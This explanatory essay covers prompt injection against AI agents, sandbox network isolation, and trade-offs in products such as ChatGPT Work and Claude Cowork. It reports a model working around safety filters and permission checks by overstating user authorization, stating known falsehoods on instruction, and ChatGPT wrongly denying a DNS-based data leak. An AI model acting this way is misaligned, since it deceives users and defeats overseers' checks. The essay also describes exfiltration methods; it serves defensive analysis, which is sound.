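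In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The low rate on direct attacks doesn't imply that Sol would have refused the phishing prompt in Anthropic's exercise. The direct attacks came from an automated attacker and presumably tried to override rules that the model already had, while Anthropic's prompt looked like ordinary work.

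### Are newer models safer?

Models are clearly getting better at resisting prompt injection. The table gives the companies' published results, which can't be ranked against each other because they come from different tests.

| Model | Date | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Restricted coding tasks | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Operating a graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
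| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injections | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injections | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% on average |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injections | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |

In figures reported by VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but persistent attackers usually succeeded in the other.

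The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* overstates what the model's perfect browser score shows. If one browser scenario in 50 were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time. A stronger attacker can also find weaknesses that a standard test misses, as Gray Swan's specially trained attacker did with earlier Claude models.

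A model that resists strangers' instructions may still follow those of a deceived user. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, its most robust model yet on the indirect injection benchmark. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In rare cases, it worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and some related cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

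The Fable 5.1 results are one version old, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). A customer who relies on a model's refusals has to check them again after each new version, even if the sandbox stays the same.

### "Nothing was sent"

A model can't refuse to leak data if it doesn't recognise the leak. When Check Point Research tested the name-lookup flaw that OpenAI fixed in February 2026, ChatGPT denied the leak and confidently said that the patient's file was stored only in a secure internal location.

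Check Point says the model didn't resist because it assumed the sandbox couldn't send data out. Under that assumption, a program that looked up strange domain names wasn't transferring anything, so the model had no reason to refuse or to ask the user for approval. This is an inference about the model's reasoning, but it is plausible because web requests from the sandbox did fail, and nothing inside the sandbox would have shown the model that a name server was passing the data on.

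If Check Point is right, the sandbox and the model's refusal aren't independent defences. A model that has learned that its sandbox is closed may be less careful about the code it runs there, and so less likely to refuse to leak data if the sandbox is in fact open.

An attacker may also be able to make a model deny a leak. For example, the creator of a custom GPT could include instructions on what to tell a worried user. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it followed instructions to state things it knew to be false more often than the company's recent models did.

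Users have little else to rely on, because they tend to see only an agent's final response, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in their study of a large public prompt injection competition. If the payroll worker receives a correct chart and a polite assurance, they see no sign of a leak. To find out whether the salaries left the sandbox, someone would have to check the provider's records of connections and name lookups, if the provider kept any.

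## What does a closed sandbox cost, and why do providers open it?

A closed sandbox would keep the salaries inside even if the model followed the hidden instruction and then denied it. But providers have been opening their sandboxes since 2025 because users want agents to do tasks that need the internet.

### What works with the network off

A closed sandbox can do any job that needs only what is already inside it, such as adding up a wage bill, drawing a chart, converting a spreadsheet to another format or testing a self-contained script. It can't look up today's exchange rate, copy a project from GitHub or submit a tax return.

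Users can fill some of these gaps themselves by typing in the exchange rate or uploading the project as a file. Typing in the rate gets tedious if it changes every day. Neither workaround helps with submitting the tax return, because that requires contacting the tax office.

In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests to make it harder for a prompt injection to send data away. The setting disables live browsing, agent mode and deep research, according to *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still spoil the answer, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted with approval. An office that only wants charts from its own files would probably lose little by turning Lockdown Mode on.

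### How much does a sandbox help?

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what models gain from a general-purpose sandbox on tasks other than programming by comparing their answers with and without one. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sandbox was a Linux container with Python and the usual scientific libraries, in which each model could run commands and edit files for up to 100 turns.

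GPT-5's score on a mathematics competition rose from 87.8% to 97.9%. The table shows the score changes for the six stronger models, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Subject | Average change, in percentage points | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +8.2 | +4.2 to +15.5 |
| Following precise instructions | +5.3 | −11.7 to +14.4 |
| Physics | +5.1 | +1.7 to +7.6 |
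| Chemistry | +4.3 | +0.5 to +14.4 |
| Questions about long documents | +2.0 | −0.7 to +6.2 |
| Biomedicine | −0.4 | −6.8 to +3.8 |

The seventh model, a small one, did worse in four of the six subjects and lost 13.5 points in mathematics. It took almost twice as many turns as the others but used the sandbox much less.

Four of the stronger models' 36 results were losses, including a drop of 6.8 points for GPT-5 in biomedicine, so Cheng and colleagues are too generous when they describe the gains as consistent across all six subjects. The losses may be partly due to the researchers' instructions to write code and not just think about the answer, which is poor advice for a medical question that mainly tests knowledge.

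The sandbox had internet access throughout, so the study doesn't directly show how well the models would do in a closed one. The stronger models used outside resources in only 6.2% of their turns, though this rose to 18.4% in chemistry. In mathematics, where they gained most, 43.4% of turns involved substantial computation. These figures suggest most of the benefit came from running code and handling files, which a closed sandbox also allows.

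But a model may depend heavily on something it fetches only once. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of compounds from their names alone. It spent a few turns installing a program that converts names into molecular structures, then relied on that program for the rest of its work. Cheng and colleagues counted package installs, and even the use of certain specialised libraries, as outside access, but a provider could install those in advance. A closed sandbox with a good set of packages would probably keep most of the gains, though confirming this would mean repeating the tests with the network off.

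One clear benefit of a sandbox needs no network access. When long documents were stored as files, models could search for the relevant passages without reading everything. Qwen3-Coder processed about 13,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models work with) per question, down from 103,000, and its accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. On other tasks, models often used more tokens. DeepSeek's chemistry answers, for example, went from 3,600 tokens to 22,000.

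Internet access also made extra work for the researchers. They had to reword the test questions so that models couldn't look up the answers, and then check a sample of the results by hand.

### From closed containers to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a command line that had "limited network access", according to the *ChatGPT agent system card*. Claude's chat sandbox launched that September with a short allowlist.

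ChatGPT Work went much further when it launched on 9 July 2026. As far as Willison could tell, its code can contact any website unless the user restricts it to a list of permitted ones. Code in ordinary ChatGPT still can't reach the internet. Work also connects to Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*).

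*Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) reports that Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, together passed 10 million users within three weeks. OpenAI planned to merge Work with ordinary ChatGPT by the end of 2026. If the merged product keeps Work's default, about a billion weekly users could move from a closed sandbox to an open one, most without knowing there was a difference.

In September 2026 OpenAI described "dots", agents that run all the time. Each has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts.

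OpenAI has been more cautious with Codex. In May 2026, a Codex cloud task had full internet access while it installed the software it needed, but by default lost that access before the agent started. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the reasons, including prompt injection, stolen code or passwords, and malware. All of these risks also apply to Work, which, according to Shlok, runs on Codex's software. So office workers got a riskier default than programmers, even though programmers are better able to judge the risk.

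Providers open the network mainly so that agents can finish more jobs. Willison was enthusiastic about Work because it can copy a project from GitHub, install its dependencies and use the project to interact with other websites. OpenAI offers Work's browser for tasks that a connected app can't complete, according to its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, not using them means giving up more. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it says it would have rejected a year earlier. The argument depends on companies being able to make these products safe, a condition Anthropic states itself.

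A closed network can also make an agent more convenient to use. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky action, and they approved about 93% of the requests, paying less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox that blocks the network by default and limits where the agent can write. Because the agent could do less damage, it needed approval less often, and requests fell by 84%. A provider that opens the network has to bring back some of those requests or rely more on the model.

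### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into stealing its user's data.

The payroll spreadsheet provides two of them because it contains both the salaries and a stranger's instruction. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the closed sandbox is supposed to block the third, a way to send data out. In Work, the program could send the salaries to the attacker's website.

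Work also puts more private data within reach. Ordinary ChatGPT starts each conversation with an empty disk, but Work keeps the files from earlier sessions. Willison had 171 folders of them by late August, and a change made in one session appeared immediately in the others. Shlok found that the agent doesn't look through other tasks' folders on its own but will if told to. A hidden instruction could therefore trigger such a search, and a salary file that the payroll office analysed in March might leak because someone opened an unrelated document in October.

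In *Claude Code for web*, Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions and considers network isolation the way to remove the third. The third is usually the easiest to remove for a code tool. The office can't chart its salaries without giving the tool private data, and it can't tell in advance which files contain a stranger's instructions.

Models have become much harder to trick since Willison's warning, so an agent that meets all three conditions won't necessarily leak data. But its user is relying mostly on the model to resist being tricked.

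### Giving code a few named functions

Providers can also keep the network closed and let code call particular functions that run outside the sandbox. For example, a developer could supply a function that returns the exchange rate for a given date. The program passes in a date, and the developer's software looks up the rate and returns it without giving the program a network connection.

ChatGPT's container.download tool, which fetches files into a closed sandbox, is a simple case. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling is more general. It lets developers choose which of their tools a program in Claude's sandbox may call. When the program calls one, it pauses until the developer's software carries out the request and returns the result. Cloudflare's Code Mode applies the same idea to services connected through MCP. It presents the services as functions, and the model writes a program that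 calls them. The program runs in a sandbox without general internet access, and the services' access keys stay outside the sandbox.

Both companies promote these designs largely as making agents more efficient. An agent normally reads the result of each tool call before deciding what to do next. With functions, a program can go through 200 timesheets, add up the hours and give the model a single total. An instruction hidden in a timesheet then reaches the model only if the program prints it. But the model doesn't review each call either, so a bad program could make hundreds of them before the model sees any output.

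How safe this is depends on what each function can do. The payroll office might consider these:

| Function | What it adds | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Get the exchange rate for a date | Access to one public number | Very little |
| Read last month's salary table | Access to private data | Steal the table, if there is also a way out |
| Message the payroll manager | Contact with one person | Mislead the manager |
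| Fetch any web address | Access to every public page | Send salaries out as part of an address |
| Email any address | Contact with anyone | Send out whole files |

Each function works like a capability, though a much narrower one than an allowlist entry grants. A program can call only the functions it was given. The developer can restrict a function, for instance by setting the recipient of a message in advance, or remove it without affecting the others.

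Functions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A program that can read the salary table and fetch any web address could be used to steal the table, so developers should check all the functions together against Willison's three conditions.

They should also check what inputs a function accepts. The file-copying service in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork became a way out of the sandbox because it would fetch from any address, even though it sounded harmless.

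ChatGPT Work combines named functions with an open network. According to Shlok, the agent can reach the user's browser, file library and past conversations only through those functions. The browser runs on a separate service and can stay logged in to the user's accounts without the agent seeing the credentials. A list of permissions sets which sites the agent may act on and whether it may move files to or from them. This careful design should protect the credentials well, but once a file from the library is in the sandbox, code there can send it anywhere the network settings allow.

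### Isolation also hides what the agent does

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why this software couldn't inspect activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined Claude's code also blocked the security software, so Cowork appeared to it as a single process.

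A company's monitoring software might raise an alarm if an unfamiliar program opened every salary file on an employee's computer, but it could easily miss the same program running inside Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterward, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Logs may not be enough for companies that have to show regulators or customers that they monitor their computers.

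In the first version of Cowork, the software that runs the agent was inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that software outside and left only the code that Claude writes inside. Claude can now respond and help with the problem when the machine fails. Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, which is plausible because the virtual machine still restricts the code that Claude writes.

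It also moved local MCP servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to work with databases outside it. Administrators can now inspect these servers like any other installed program, but the virtual machine no longer confines a malicious one.

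Named functions can restore some of the lost visibility. Every call passes through software outside the sandbox, which can record much more than a firewall could about encrypted web traffic. For example, it can record that a program asked for October's salary table at 3 p.m. and then messaged the payroll manager.
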